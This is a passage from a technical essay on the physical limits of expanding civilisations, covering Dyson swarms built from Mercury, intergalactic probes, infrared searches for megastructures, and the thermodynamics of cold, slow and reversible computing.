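An expanding civilisation gains matter at its front and loses it by converting it into energy. In one second the front sweeps through a shell with an area of 4π(vt)² and a thickness of v. If the density is ρ, it gains 4πρv³t² kilograms per second. Sandberg's essay gives this term as 4πρvt², which leaves out two factors of v and does not have the units of mass per second. The corrected balance is

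dM/dt = 4πρv³t² − MΦ/c²,

where M is the mass the civilisation has on hand and Φ is its power per kilogram.

The total mass gained by time t is (4/3)πρv³t³. The civilisation cannot release more than c² times that much energy, so its average power up to time t is at most

(4/3)πρv³c²t².

This limit does not contain Φ. A civilisation could save fuel and burn it in a burst, but over the long run its power cannot grow faster than t².

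If Φ is constant, the balance implies that losses stay small for a long time, while mass and power both grow as t³. After roughly c²/Φ seconds, or 28 million years at 100 watts per kilogram, the civilisation burns matter about as fast as it arrives. Its mass is then close to 4πρv³c²t²/Φ, and its power, which is Φ times the mass, is close to 4πρv³c²t² whatever the value of Φ.

Sandberg points out that if Φ grows faster than t², the system eventually runs out of mass. Its stock of matter shrinks towards zero, but new matter keeps arriving at the front, so the power can still rise as t².

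Heat sets a limit of the same form, because it has to leave through the same surface that matter enters. Near the Sun, the galaxy contains about 7 × 10⁻²¹ kilograms of matter per cubic metre. A front that moved at half the speed of light and turned all this matter into energy on arrival would release about 92,000 watts per square metre. At 300 K, each square metre can radiate only 459 watts, half a per cent of that. Even hydrogen fusion, which yields only 0.7 per cent as much energy, could slightly exceed the cooling limit in a crowded part of a galaxy.

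Stored information can grow somewhat faster, because the Bekenstein bound rises as t⁴. For an expansion at the speed of light, Sandberg puts the maximum at (4/3)πKc⁴ρt⁴ bits, where K is the bound for one kilogram and a radius of one metre. If ρ is the density of matter near the Sun, the maximum is roughly 10¹⁰⁰ bits after 1,000 years, and the next doubling takes 190 years. If a civilisation stored one bit on each atomic nucleus, its storage would grow as t³ instead.

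### Dismantling Mercury

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculate that a few hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch an expansion across galaxies. They use exploratory engineering, the study of what known physics allows and future engineers could plausibly build. They assume that people will eventually be able to do anything that nature does and to automate any task they can perform.

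Their power source is a Dyson swarm, a cloud of separate collectors orbiting the Sun. The physicist Freeman Dyson first wrote of a "spherical shell", but soon told critics he meant a swarm, as *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) recounts. A solid shell around a star would be very unstable.

Armstrong and Sandberg would build the swarm from Mercury. A sphere around the Sun at Mercury's distance has an area of 4.2 × 10²² square metres. Half of the planet's mass spread over that area would be 3.9 kilograms per square metre, as much as a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. They expect to need only a much thinner reflecting film, held on a frame of struts, to focus sunlight on heat engines or solar cells.

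The work begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. A third of the sunlight becomes useful power, and a tenth of that lifts material into space at nine megajoules per kilogram. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, and each batch takes five years to process and place in orbit. On these assumptions, the first panels deliver three gigawatts and lift 33 kilograms a second. In five years they lift enough material for about 670 square kilometres of collectors, which then power the next round. Armstrong and Sandberg find that Mercury is gone after 31 years, most of it in the last four. The last batches would still need five years of processing.

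The schedule is so short because the collectors quickly generate as much energy as it takes to make them. Lifting and processing enough material for one square metre takes about 700 megajoules, and the finished collector delivers 3,000 watts, so it generates that much energy in less than three days. Today's solar panels take about a year. But the schedule does not depend much on the energy needed per square metre. If it were 100 times as high, the work would take about 120 years under the same assumptions.

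The plan accounts for energy and processing time but not for building the mines, launchers and refineries, which would have to multiply just as fast. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that the core might be hard to cool, but they do not calculate the heat that the work itself would release. Lifting all of Mercury takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and on their assumptions another 1.6 × 10³¹ joules go into processing and losses. If all of that turned into heat on the planet during the last four years, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 K to radiate it, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Even 1 per cent of it would heat the surface to about 4,000 K, hot enough to boil rock.

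Material launched at about 1,000 K could carry away 1 or 2 per cent of the heat. Each further 1 per cent would take at least 1,200 years to radiate from a surface at 1,000 K. The 31-year schedule therefore works only if nearly all the processing happens in space. Heat limits this project long before energy does, though a delay of even several thousand years is short compared with a journey between galaxies.

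### Probes for every galaxy within reach

The finished swarm would power launchers, such as long magnetic guns, that fire small probes directly at other galaxies. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that lands on an asteroid or planet and builds copies of itself and anything else the project needs. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a 30-gram replicator, since a one-gram acorn can grow into an oak. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, from a design that the engineer Robert Freitas published in 1980.

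The expansion of the universe limits the number of targets. Distant galaxies recede faster and faster, and beyond a certain distance a probe can never reach them. Probes travelling at half the speed of light can reach galaxies that are now up to 4 billion light-years away, which rises to 13 billion light-years at 99 per cent of the speed of light. So the polynomial growth of an expanding civilisation also stops once the civilisation has taken everything it can reach.

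Armstrong and Sandberg allow two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at 99 per cent of the speed of light, because more probes would hit dust at that speed. They assume that half of the launch energy is lost.

| Means of stopping | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of probe | Energy per probe | Galaxies within reach | Output of the swarm needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission rocket | 50% | 35 tonnes | 4.9 × 10²⁰ J | 116 million | 30 minutes |
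| Fusion rocket | 80% | 15 tonnes | 9.0 × 10²⁰ J | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter rocket | 99% | 5 kg | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ J | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |
| No rocket | 99% | 1 kg | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ J | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

A probe without a rocket relies on the expansion of the universe to slow it gradually relative to the galaxies it passes. This works only for the most distant targets. If the replicators weighed 500 tonnes, the launches would use between 750 and 11,400 years of the swarm's output.

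The expansion needs so little energy that the argument that one group is enough becomes stronger. A group that controlled a millionth of the swarm could collect enough energy for the whole fission programme in 56 years, or for the fusion programme in about 700. Armstrong and Sandberg name several groups that might want to do so. Some people would like to fill the universe with happy lives, some love space exploration, and some would want to escape from a dominant power. At speeds close to that of light, fugitives could get so far ahead that the expansion of the universe would put them out of reach forever. To prevent such escapes, the dominant power might send its own probes everywhere first.

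Armstrong and Sandberg disagree with Hanson about what the expansion would look like. In their scenario, probes fly straight to their targets, so two or three generations of replicators are enough to reach every available star. That leaves little time for selection to favour wasteful colonists, so the founders' goals could survive. Such an expansion might also be much harder to notice than Hanson's burning front.

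### Stopping at the destination

Slowing down is the most doubtful step. The launcher stays at home, so the probe must carry everything it needs to stop. For an exhaust speed u and an initial speed v, a rocket that ends with mass m₁ must start its braking with a mass

m₀ = m₁ × exp[artanh(v/c)/(u/c)].

For the fission rocket, u is 4 per cent of the speed of light and v is 50 per cent. The ratio of the two masses is then about a million, so a final mass of 30 grams requires an initial mass of 31 tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the rocket captures 90 per cent of the theoretical energy of fission and that 95 per cent of its mass is fuel. They admit that their claim to be conservative may be weakest here.

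If the rocket were half as efficient, the probe would need a mass of about 9,600 tonnes. The swarm could still launch the whole fleet in less than a week, but the fleet would need about 90 times as much uranium-235 as Mercury contains, by Armstrong and Sandberg's estimate of the planet's uranium. Fuel would then be the tightest limit, and the builders would have to mine other planets or send probes to far fewer galaxies.

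The fission design has a worse problem near the end of its braking. A bare sphere of uranium-235 needs a mass of about 50 kilograms to sustain a chain reaction, but the rocket is still moving at 29 per cent of the speed of light when it has shrunk to that mass. Dissolving the uranium in water can reduce the critical mass to a little under one kilogram, but when the rocket has shrunk to one kilogram, it is still moving at 14 per cent of the speed of light. A final mass of 100 kilograms instead of 30 grams would avoid the problem but raise the launch time from half an hour to about 70 days.

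The fuel also makes the probe harder to protect from dust. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a probe can survive an impact with the energy of a grenade blast. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, a dust grain weighing just over a billionth of a gram hits with that much energy. To keep collisions rare, they give every probe a cross-section of one square centimetre. A 35-tonne probe of that width would be 18 kilometres long even if it were solid uranium. A shorter, wider probe would hit many more grains, although so much metal could also shield it.

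They warn that if the larger grains were ten times as common as they assume, it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies nearest to us. But their own formula implies that 40 probes per galaxy would still be enough for targets up to a tenth of the maximum distance, or 1.3 billion light-years. The number of reachable galaxies would fall from 4 billion to about 4 million.

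Magnetic sails, which brake against the target galaxy's magnetic field, could replace most of the fuel, but nobody has tested one at such speeds. Travel within the Milky Way is much easier. A fusion-powered probe designed to travel at a tenth of the speed of light with the full 500-tonne replicator would weigh about 1,600 tonnes. Sending one to each of the galaxy's 250 billion stars would take 34 days of the swarm's output, and the last would arrive in about 750,000 years. Expansion across the galaxy therefore would not require tiny replicators or extreme speeds.

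### Limits from starlight and from stellar mass

Haqq-Misra, Vidal and Profitiliotis (2025), in *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, question whether long-lived civilisations would follow this path of growing energy use. They separate exploration, which enlarges the region a civilisation can draw on, from exploitation, which increases its energy use. Kardashev's scale is often taken to mean that both grow together. Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis, with another colleague, developed ten scenarios for humanity 1,000 years from now. In these, the region humanity can draw on often grows to the size of the solar system, while its energy use rises much less. Humanity uses more energy than reaches Earth as sunlight in only one scenario.

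They read Kardashev's types as points on a "luminosity limit", the most energy that starlight can provide within a radius R. A line fitted through planet, star, galaxy and universe gives about 10^13.4 × R^1.5 joules a year, with R in metres. They add that no civilisation can reach this limit, because the second law of thermodynamics keeps the useful output of any process below its input:

η = X/S < 1,

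where X is the useful energy per year and S is the starlight available per year.

The inequality is correct but not very restrictive. By Wright's formula, a shell at 300 K can turn 95 per cent of the Sun's output into useful work. The fitted line is not an upper limit. The swarm at Mercury's distance would capture a third of the Sun's light, about 11,000 times the energy the line gives for that radius. This is possible because a star shines from the centre of its region, so collectors close to it can catch all its light.

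Their second limit concerns duration. A civilisation that uses X joules a year for t years, from matter with total mass M, must satisfy

ε = Xt/(Mc²) < 1.

Over ten billion years, the Sun turns only about 0.07 per cent of its mass into light. A civilisation that could convert the rest into energy would have almost 1,500 times as much. It might lift gas off its star and fuse it elsewhere, or drop the gas onto a dense object such as a neutron star. Vidal has suggested that some known pairs of stars, in which one pulls gas from the other, could be "stellivores", civilisations that feed on stars.

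Haqq-Misra and colleagues list an energy use of 2.8 × 10⁴⁰ joules a year for a stellivore built around a neutron star, a rate that would use up the Sun's mass-energy in about six million years. The figure is hard to believe because it is about 50 times the power at which light from infalling gas would normally push more gas away. Nothing observed so far requires a technological explanation for these systems. Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Vidal, in *Thermodynamic Limits and Search Strategies for Long-Lived Technospheres*, propose testing whether the systems' paths through space look goal-directed.

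### Waste heat from other galaxies

If civilisations capture starlight on a large scale, astronomers should be able to detect it. A collector at 300 K absorbs visible light and emits infrared radiation, mostly at wavelengths of about 10 micrometres. A galaxy full of Dyson swarms would therefore look unusually dim in visible light and bright in the infrared.

In 2015 Roger Griffith and colleagues searched for such galaxies among about 100,000 sources from WISE, a space telescope that mapped the whole sky in the infrared. They selected galaxies by colour and found no convincing case. The method could detect only swarms that captured at least 50 to 80 per cent of a galaxy's starlight, according to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026). Ordinary dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared, so it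 hides swarms that capture less.

Curtis and colleagues studied far fewer galaxies, 129, but in much more detail. They fitted measurements in 24 bands, from ultraviolet to infrared, with a model of each galaxy's stars, gas, dust and central black hole, and tested whether adding Dyson swarms improved the fit. The model conserves energy, so any energy the swarms emit as infrared light is subtracted from the visible starlight.

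Curtis and colleagues checked the method by adding simulated signals from swarms at 300 K to the data. In galaxies that form few new stars, the method could detect swarms that captured as little as 4 to 5 per cent of the starlight. Including swarms did not improve the fit for any of the 129 real galaxies. For the quietest galaxies, the typical upper limit was below 0.3 per cent, but the detection threshold of 4 to 5 per cent is the safer figure. They conclude with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2.6 per cent of galaxies have swarms that capture a quarter of their starlight.

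Another 2026 study, by Huang and colleagues, used about 20,000 nearby galaxies and limited the captured share to between 1.7 and 2.9 per cent. Curtis and colleagues point out that these figures apply to a typical galaxy, not to each one. Huang and colleagues excluded galaxies whose infrared colours resembled those of bursts of star formation or active black holes, but a galaxy full of swarms could look the same.

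### Candidates near the Sun

Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University, looks for swarms around individual stars. In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) started with about five million stars within 300 parsecs (roughly 1,000 light-years). About 320,000 of them had usable measurements at 12 and 22 micrometres. The team compared these with 220,745 models of stars surrounded by partial swarms. The modelled swarms had temperatures from 100 to 700 K and captured at least a tenth of the starlight. About 11,000 stars matched a model reasonably well. After removing stars in dusty clouds, weak signals and blurred images, the team had seven candidates, all small red stars called M dwarfs.

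Within weeks, *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024) reported radio sources close to three of the seven candidates, labelled A, B and G. M dwarfs rarely give off detectable, persistent radio waves, but galaxies with active black holes often do. WISE blurs a point of light over about 6 arcseconds at 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22, so a distant galaxy behind a star can make the star look brighter than it is.

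*Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) extended the check to nine candidates. The infrared light from candidates B and C very probably came from other objects, and there was evidence that the light from A did too. Four others showed weak signs of contamination, and candidates D and I showed no obvious signs.

Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, observed candidates D and E with the James Webb Space Telescope in 2025 and found a galaxy within about one arcsecond of each star. Those galaxies produce the extra infrared light. The one behind D seems to contain a black hole surrounded by hot dust, and the one behind E is forming stars rapidly. D had passed the archive check, so passing that check does not rule out a background galaxy.

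*An unresolved extreme warm infrared excess toward a nearby low-mass star* (September 2026) describes a new case, with a strong signal in every suitable WISE exposure. A known neighbour 6.1 arcseconds away cannot explain the signal, but warm dust around the star or a hidden galaxy almost directly behind it could. Given what happened to D and E, a hidden galaxy seems a good guess until astronomers observe the source with a sharper telescope.

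### What the searches could miss

The galaxy surveys are evidence against civilisations that capture a large share of the starlight in nearby galaxies and run their machines at warm temperatures. They do not rule out expansion, and they provide little evidence about a civilisation with a few thousand swarms, which would be too faint to detect against the light of its galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg think a cautious civilisation could put a swarm around one star in a galaxy and send probes to the others without anyone noticing.

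The bound of 2.6 per cent also treats the 129 galaxies as independent samples. An expanding civilisation would fill neighbouring galaxies one after another, so galaxies near each other would probably all be full or all be empty. The survey therefore shows that no civilisation has visibly filled our neighbourhood, but is weaker evidence about the rest of the universe.

The faster a civilisation expands, the less time we would have to see it before it arrived. If it starts at a distance d and expands at speed v, its first light reaches us after d/c and its probes after d/v, if we ignore the expansion of the universe. Astronomers could see it only between those two times. For a distance of one billion light-years, that interval is a billion years at half the speed of light, but only 10 million years at 99 per cent. The absence of any visible expanding civilisation is therefore strong evidence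 against slow expansion that began nearby long ago, but weak evidence against fast expansion that began far away.

Hanson built a second model on this effect with Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson, in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They suppose that a planet must pass several very unlikely steps to produce a civilisation. The chance of having passed n such steps by time t grows as tⁿ, so most civilisations should appear much later than ours. To explain why we are early, they propose that expanding civilisations fill the universe and leave no room for latecomers. On their estimate, such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and we could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. In their model, we don't see them because they expand so fast that we would be unlikely to exist at a time when they were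 visible.

The forum post *optimistic resolution of the fermi paradox* presents this as reassuring, because an early date would explain the empty sky without assuming that civilisations usually destroy themselves. But this explanation works only if we really are early. If only a few steps were hard and planets around small, long-lived stars are mostly uninhabitable, our date needs no special explanation.

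Without such a model, the lack of any sign of other civilisations is harder to explain. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have reached us from 2.6 million galaxies if they had left two billion years ago. At 99 per cent of the speed of light and with a start five billion years ago, they could have reached us from 388 million. Either civilisations that expand are extremely rare, or they are hard to see, or some step in the plan is much harder than it looks. Kurzweil prefers the first explanation and concludes that we are probably ahead of any others.

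Searches can also miss collectors that are too cold. WISE detects collectors at a few hundred kelvin, and colder ones give off their heat at longer wavelengths. The physicist Brian Lacki searched data from the Planck satellite for galaxies enclosed completely at temperatures just above that of the cosmic background radiation. He found none among about three million, but the search could not detect partial enclosure. *Slysh haloes* (2026) considers cold machines around single stars, which would glow at far-infrared and submillimetre wavelengths. If building material is scarce, a civilisation will probably keep its collectors small and warm, where infrared surveys can find them. If it cares most about making its energy last, it has a reason to run its machines cold or to wait for a colder universe, and the searches so far would probably have missed it.

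## A cold and slow civilisation

A civilisation that has already gathered all the matter it can reach can do more computing only by using energy more efficiently. One way is to run its machines cold. The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a cold machine can erase more bits with the same energy, but it has to work much more slowly.

### More bits per joule, fewer per second

At temperature T, a stock of E joules can pay for at most

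N = E/(kT ln 2)

bit erasures. Radiation left over from the early universe, the cosmic background, fills all of space and has a temperature of about 2.7 K. Cooling a computer from 300 K to 2.7 K lets the same energy erase about 110 times as many bits.

The cost is speed. A black surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, and dividing by the energy of one erasure gives

σT³/(k ln 2)

erasures per second for each square metre. At a tenth of the temperature, a joule goes ten times as far, but the same radiator supports only a thousandth as many erasures per second. Very cold surfaces do even worse because they absorb background radiation as well. The table subtracts that absorbed heat.

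| Temperature | Bits erased per joule | Bits erased per second per square metre | Time for one square metre to shed one joule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10²³ | 2 milliseconds |
| 100 K | 10²¹ | 6 × 10²¹ | 0.2 seconds |
| 30 K | 3.5 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ | 22 seconds |
| 10 K | 10²² | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 30 minutes |
| 3 K | 3.5 × 10²² | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 8 days |

A machine at 3 K does 100 times as much computation per joule as one at 300 K, but needs about three million times the radiating area to compute as fast.

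Refrigerating a computer below the temperature of its surroundings does not reduce the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, so only naturally cold surroundings bring a saving. When an ideal refrigerator moves heat from a cold machine at T₁ to warm surroundings at T₂, it releases T₂/T₁ times as much heat as it removes. Erasing a bit at T₁ therefore takes at least kT₁ ln 2 × T₂/T₁, or kT₂ ln 2, the same as erasing it at T₂.

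Computing more slowly also has diminishing returns. If a civilisation has a fixed radiating area and spreads its energy E evenly over a time t, its power is E/t. Its temperature then falls as t to the power of −1/4, and the total number of erasures grows only as t to the power of 1/4, so taking 10,000 times as long yields ten times as much computing. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, derive this rule for a civilisation with a deadline.

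### Moving to the cold edge of the Galaxy

Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, argue that advanced civilisations would move to the outskirts of the Milky Way in search of cold surroundings. Starlight warms any solid body between the stars, and it is weaker further out. Beyond about 65,000 light-years from the centre, the Galaxy's light weakens roughly as 1/R² with distance R. Since the fourth power of the body's temperature T is proportional to that light, T falls as 1/√R and the number of bits per joule rises as √R, until the background radiation prevents further cooling.

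The argument has eight premises. Three are general: Earth is not special, the laws of physics hold everywhere, and life and intelligence arise naturally. Two describe the Galaxy: matter and radiation decrease towards its edge, and habitable planets form only in a certain zone, although advanced civilisations can leave it. Two more imply that those civilisations stay compact: interstellar travel is possible but slow and expensive, and engineering on scales much larger than a planetary system remains difficult for every civilisation.

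Ćirković and Bradbury think the most controversial premise is the last one, that advanced civilisations try to process information as efficiently as possible. They defend it by saying that a society devoted to pleasure and one devoted to achievement would both want as much computing as they could get.

The temperature argument is weaker than it sounds. Its proponents' own figures give starlight near the Sun an energy density of 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per cubic metre and the background radiation 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. At that combined density, a large black body far from any star would settle at about 3.5 K. A computer at that temperature would become only about 27 per cent more efficient by moving to the emptiest intergalactic space. A computer that runs on a star's light can gain far more by spreading out its radiators than by moving its star.

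Raw material also becomes scarce quickly farther out. The disc's density falls to 37 per cent of its previous value with roughly every 10,000 light-years outwards. Moving from 65,000 to 75,000 light-years would raise the number of bits per joule by at most 7 per cent and leave the civilisation with little more than a third as much matter nearby.

Safety is a better reason to move, because supernovae and gamma-ray bursts are rarer far from the centre. The outer Galaxy also has gas that stars have processed less, which a civilisation could fuse under control instead of letting stars waste the energy. A cargo moving at a thousandth of the speed of light has kinetic energy equal to only half a millionth of its mass-energy, though the journey would take tens of millions of years.

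If all civilisations moved outwards, searches closer to the centre could miss them. But this explanation of the empty sky also fails if a few civilisations stay and expand.

### Dyson's plan for endless thought

Cooling would be far more valuable if it could go on forever. In 1979 Freeman Dyson proposed a way to think infinitely many thoughts with a finite amount of energy in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling.

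He assumed that a living system thinks at a speed proportional to its temperature, T. Each thought also uses energy in proportion to T, so the power needed is proportional to T². Suppose the temperature falls with time as 1/tᵖ. The total amount of thought is proportional to the sum of T over all time, which is infinite if p is 1 or less. The total energy is proportional to the sum of T², which is finite if p is greater than 1/2. Any p between 1/2 and 1 therefore seems to allow endless thought on a finite amount of energy.

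Waste heat prevents this version from working. Dyson estimated that matter can radiate heat at a rate of at most T³ times a constant that depends on its number of electrons. Heat production falls only as T², so below some temperature the system produces more heat than it can radiate. *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe* explains that this minimum temperature exists because a complex society cannot function with arbitrarily few electrons.

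Dyson's solution was hibernation, in which the system thinks part of the time but radiates all the time. If it is awake for a fraction of the time proportional to T, its average heat output also falls as T³, and the radiator can shed it. The total thought is then the sum of T² over time, and the total energy is the sum of T³. For p between 1/3 and 1/2, the thought is still infinite and the energy finite. With p = 0.4, for example, total thought grows as t to the power of 0.2, so each doubling takes 31 times as long as all the time before it.

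Life that continues forever also needs somewhere to store its memories, and a digital memory built from finite matter and energy eventually fills up. According to *Scientific Eschatology*, Dyson suggested storing information in the angles between objects such as stars, which could record increasing detail as the universe expanded.

The scheme requires surroundings that cool towards absolute zero, but the accelerating expansion of the universe prevents that. As the expansion accelerates, distant matter passes beyond a horizon from which nothing can return. This horizon gives off extremely weak radiation, with a temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K. A machine colder than that cannot shed heat into its surroundings, so each erasure requires at least about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules. A finite stock of energy therefore allows an enormous but finite number of erasures.

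Krauss and Starkman argue more broadly, in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, that a civilisation can recover only finite amounts of energy and information however the universe expands, so its conscious lifetime must be finite. Dyson replied that his idea could still work with analogue computers, which use smoothly varying quantities instead of separate states. But *The Beginning and the End* (2013) notes that his original scheme fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating.

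Krauss and Starkman saw computing that releases almost no heat as the one remaining possibility, but they doubted that even this could continue forever. A machine with finite memory must eventually erase something or return to an earlier state.

### Sleeping until the universe cools

A civilisation with a finite future can still benefit from waiting. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that advanced civilisations may be aestivating, as some animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. Such a civilisation would spread early, secure its matter and then wait for the background radiation to cool.

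The temperature of the cosmic microwave background falls exponentially as space expands. By one estimate, it will drop below the temperature of the cosmological horizon in about 1.4 trillion years. It will by then have fallen from 2.7 K to 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ K, so a joule saved until then could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as one used now. By this calculation, the mass-energy of the Earth could then power more computing than burning the entire observable universe could today.

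The factor of 10³⁰ only compares temperatures, however, and a machine at the lower temperature hardly works. Sandberg and colleagues calculate results for a civilisation 330 million light-years across that converts the ordinary matter of a galaxy supercluster into energy. The last column of the table compares each result with that of using the same energy at 2.7 K.

| Working temperature | Time to use up the energy | Total bits erased | Gain |
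|---|---|---|---|
| 7.6 × 10⁻⁶ K | 10³³ years | 2.5 × 10⁹⁰ | 360,000 |
| 10⁻⁸ K | 6 × 10⁴⁴ years | 10⁹³ | 270 million |
| 10⁻³⁰ K | about 10¹³² years | 10¹¹⁵ | about 10³⁰ |

The paper gives 10⁸⁰ erasures for the warmest case, but its formula yields 2.5 × 10⁹⁰. In the coldest case, the whole civilisation needs about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat of a single erasure. Its computers would have to last about 10¹³² years, but if protons decay, as some theories predict, there might be no matter left to build them from after about 10³⁴ years. If computation had to end by then, the gain from waiting would be closer to a factor of a million than to 10³⁰.

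Cooling also stops reducing errors at around 10⁻⁸ K. Above that temperature, stored bits are flipped mostly by heat. Below it, they are flipped mostly by particles tunnelling through the barriers that hold the bits in place, which cooling doesn't prevent. The background temperature will fall to 10⁻⁸ K in about 270 billion years, and Sandberg and colleagues suggest this might be a sensible time to wake up.

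A sleeping civilisation must also survive the wait. At the rate of cooling Sandberg and colleagues estimate, the value of a joule grows by one part in 20 billion a year, so waiting is worthwhile only if the annual chance of losing everything is smaller than that. If the annual risk were one in ten billion, the chance of surviving 1.4 trillion years would be about 10⁻⁶¹, too small for even a 10³⁰-fold gain to make up for. They answer that a civilisation could keep adding backup copies, so that its risk falls over time. Backups protect better against accidents, which strike copies separately, than against an enemy or a design flaw that threatens them all.

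Aestivation can explain the empty sky only under further assumptions. Some civilisations must have matured long before ours, spread widely, solved their internal conflicts and kept control of their territory. At least some of them must choose to sleep, and they must be nearly invisible while they sleep.

The hardest claim to defend is that the sleepers would be invisible. One of the paper's authors concedes in the post *Hidden universal expansion* that they should still have machines at work gathering gas between galaxies and stopping stars from drifting away. Some of that work would be conspicuous. Steering one large galaxy away from a collision over a billion years would release as much power as 500 trillion Suns, and astronomers have seen nothing of the kind. A civilisation that could turn the rest of a star's mass into energy would lose little by letting it shine, but one that relied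 on fusion would have good reason to put its stars out.

### Whether anyone has to wait

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that erasure uses up negentropy rather than energy, which is conserved. Negentropy is the amount by which a system's entropy falls short of its maximum. A blank memory, for example, has negentropy. Swapping a random bit for one of its zeros clears the random bit and uses up one bit of negentropy, at any temperature.

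Two bodies at different temperatures also contain negentropy. An ideal heat engine running between them can power a bit eraser that puts the unwanted entropy into the cooler body, and no heat has to go into space. The process stops when both bodies reach the same temperature. Take two blocks that each store 1,000 joules per degree, one at 400 K and the other at 100 K. They end at 250 K, their entropy rises by

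1,000 × ln(250²/(400 × 100)) ≈ 446 joules per kelvin,

and dividing by k ln 2 gives about 5 × 10²⁵ erasures. The temperature of the cosmic background does not appear in the calculation, so the result is the same this year or in a trillion years.

The present universe is full of such differences, between hot stars and cold planets for example. Bennett and colleagues conclude that waiting has no advantage until a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it to a single temperature. Only then is the difference between that matter and the sky the last resource left. If the matter has heat capacity C and temperature T₁, and the sky has temperature T₂, the number of erasures still available is

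C/(k ln 2) × (T₁/T₂ − 1 − ln(T₁/T₂)).

For a very cold sky, this grows as 1/T₂, as in the aestivation hypothesis. At this stage, using the temperature difference before the sky has finished cooling reduces the total number of erasures. Suppose the matter starts at the temperature of the sky, which then cools to half that temperature. Waiting until the cooling ends yields 0.31 × C/(k ln 2) erasures. Using the temperature difference in two equal steps yields 0.14 × C/(k ln 2), and using it continuously yields almost none.

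Both sides are partly right. The most work a civilisation can later extract from a store with energy U and entropy S is U − T₂S plus a constant, where T₂ is the final temperature of the sky. Erasing a bit inside a sealed store today adds k ln 2 to S and leaves U unchanged. This reduces the later work by kT₂ ln 2, which is exactly the work needed to erase one bit at that time. Each erasure now therefore means one fewer erasure in the far future, not 10³⁰ fewer. A civilisation can still gain greatly by saving its energy for later, but it does not have to stay dormant until then.

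This works only if the heat stays inside the store. If heat escapes into space today, the civilisation permanently loses energy that could have powered about 4 × 10⁵² erasures per joule at the final temperature. So although the objection removes the reason to stay dormant, an active civilisation might still be hard to see, because it would need almost perfect insulation and nearly reversible machines.

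The argument is older than either paper. In the June 2014 mailing-list discussion *for the fermi paradox fans*, Sandberg (2014) asked how anyone could reversibly dump a bit into the background radiation. He suspected that making the resources for error correction would take more now than in a colder future. Hanson (2014) replied that usable energy can erase the same number of bits over a wide range of temperatures. But he saw another reason to delay, because huge black holes can hold the most entropy and take a long time to build and exploit. Sandberg later confirmed to Bennett and colleagues that they had summarised his argument fairly.

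They add that their simple model leaves out the thinning of the background radiation and the finite size of atoms, either of which could make both calculations wrong. In his post *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, Hanson also argues that a civilisation would have to stay alert for attacks.

### What slow circuits save

Hanson agrees that advanced machines should run slowly, but takes this as a reason to start early. The saving comes from the way circuits move charge. Connecting a wire of capacitance C suddenly to a supply at voltage V turns CV²/2 joules into heat. If the voltage instead rises steadily over a time τ, the current is CV/τ, and the heat lost in a resistance R is

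(CV/τ)² × R × τ = CV² × RC/τ.

When τ is 100 times RC, the loss is a fiftieth of that from sudden switching, and doubling τ halves the loss. The circuit can then return the charge to the supply just as slowly.

Slowing down reduces the entropy produced per step only up to a point, however. Bennett and colleagues point out that if errors occur at a steady rate, a slower step collects more of them. A step of duration τ then produces entropy a/τ + bτ, where a measures friction and b the error rate. This is lowest, at 2√(ab), when τ = √(a/b). Cutting the error rate to a hundredth makes the best step ten times as long and reduces the entropy to a tenth. Cold machines have fewer thermal errors, so they can benefit from running more slowly. Leaking current sets a similar limit in ordinary transistors, because more of it leaks during a slower step.

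Small-scale hardware has demonstrated the principle. In 2021 Christopher Ayala and colleagues at Yokohama National University described MANA, a four-bit superconducting processor with more than 20,000 junctions. Each junction used about 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules to switch at 4.2 K, roughly 35 times the Landauer limit at that temperature. On a warm planet, cooling the processor would multiply the energy needed by about 70 even with an ideal refrigerator, and by much more with a real one. MANA's junctions switch gradually to save energy, but its logic still discards information. In 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing tested a silicon chip that recovered part of its switching energy in a resonator, a circuit in which energy moves back and forth. The saving was far below the thousandfold that theory allows, and conventional chips still did practically all commercial computing in 2026.

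A mature reversible computer would be limited mainly by time and matter rather than energy. It would still use energy to correct errors, prepare blank memory and record its results. It would also need more hardware than a conventional computer, because each part works more slowly and temporary results take up memory until the machine has run backwards to clear them.

### A quiet singularity

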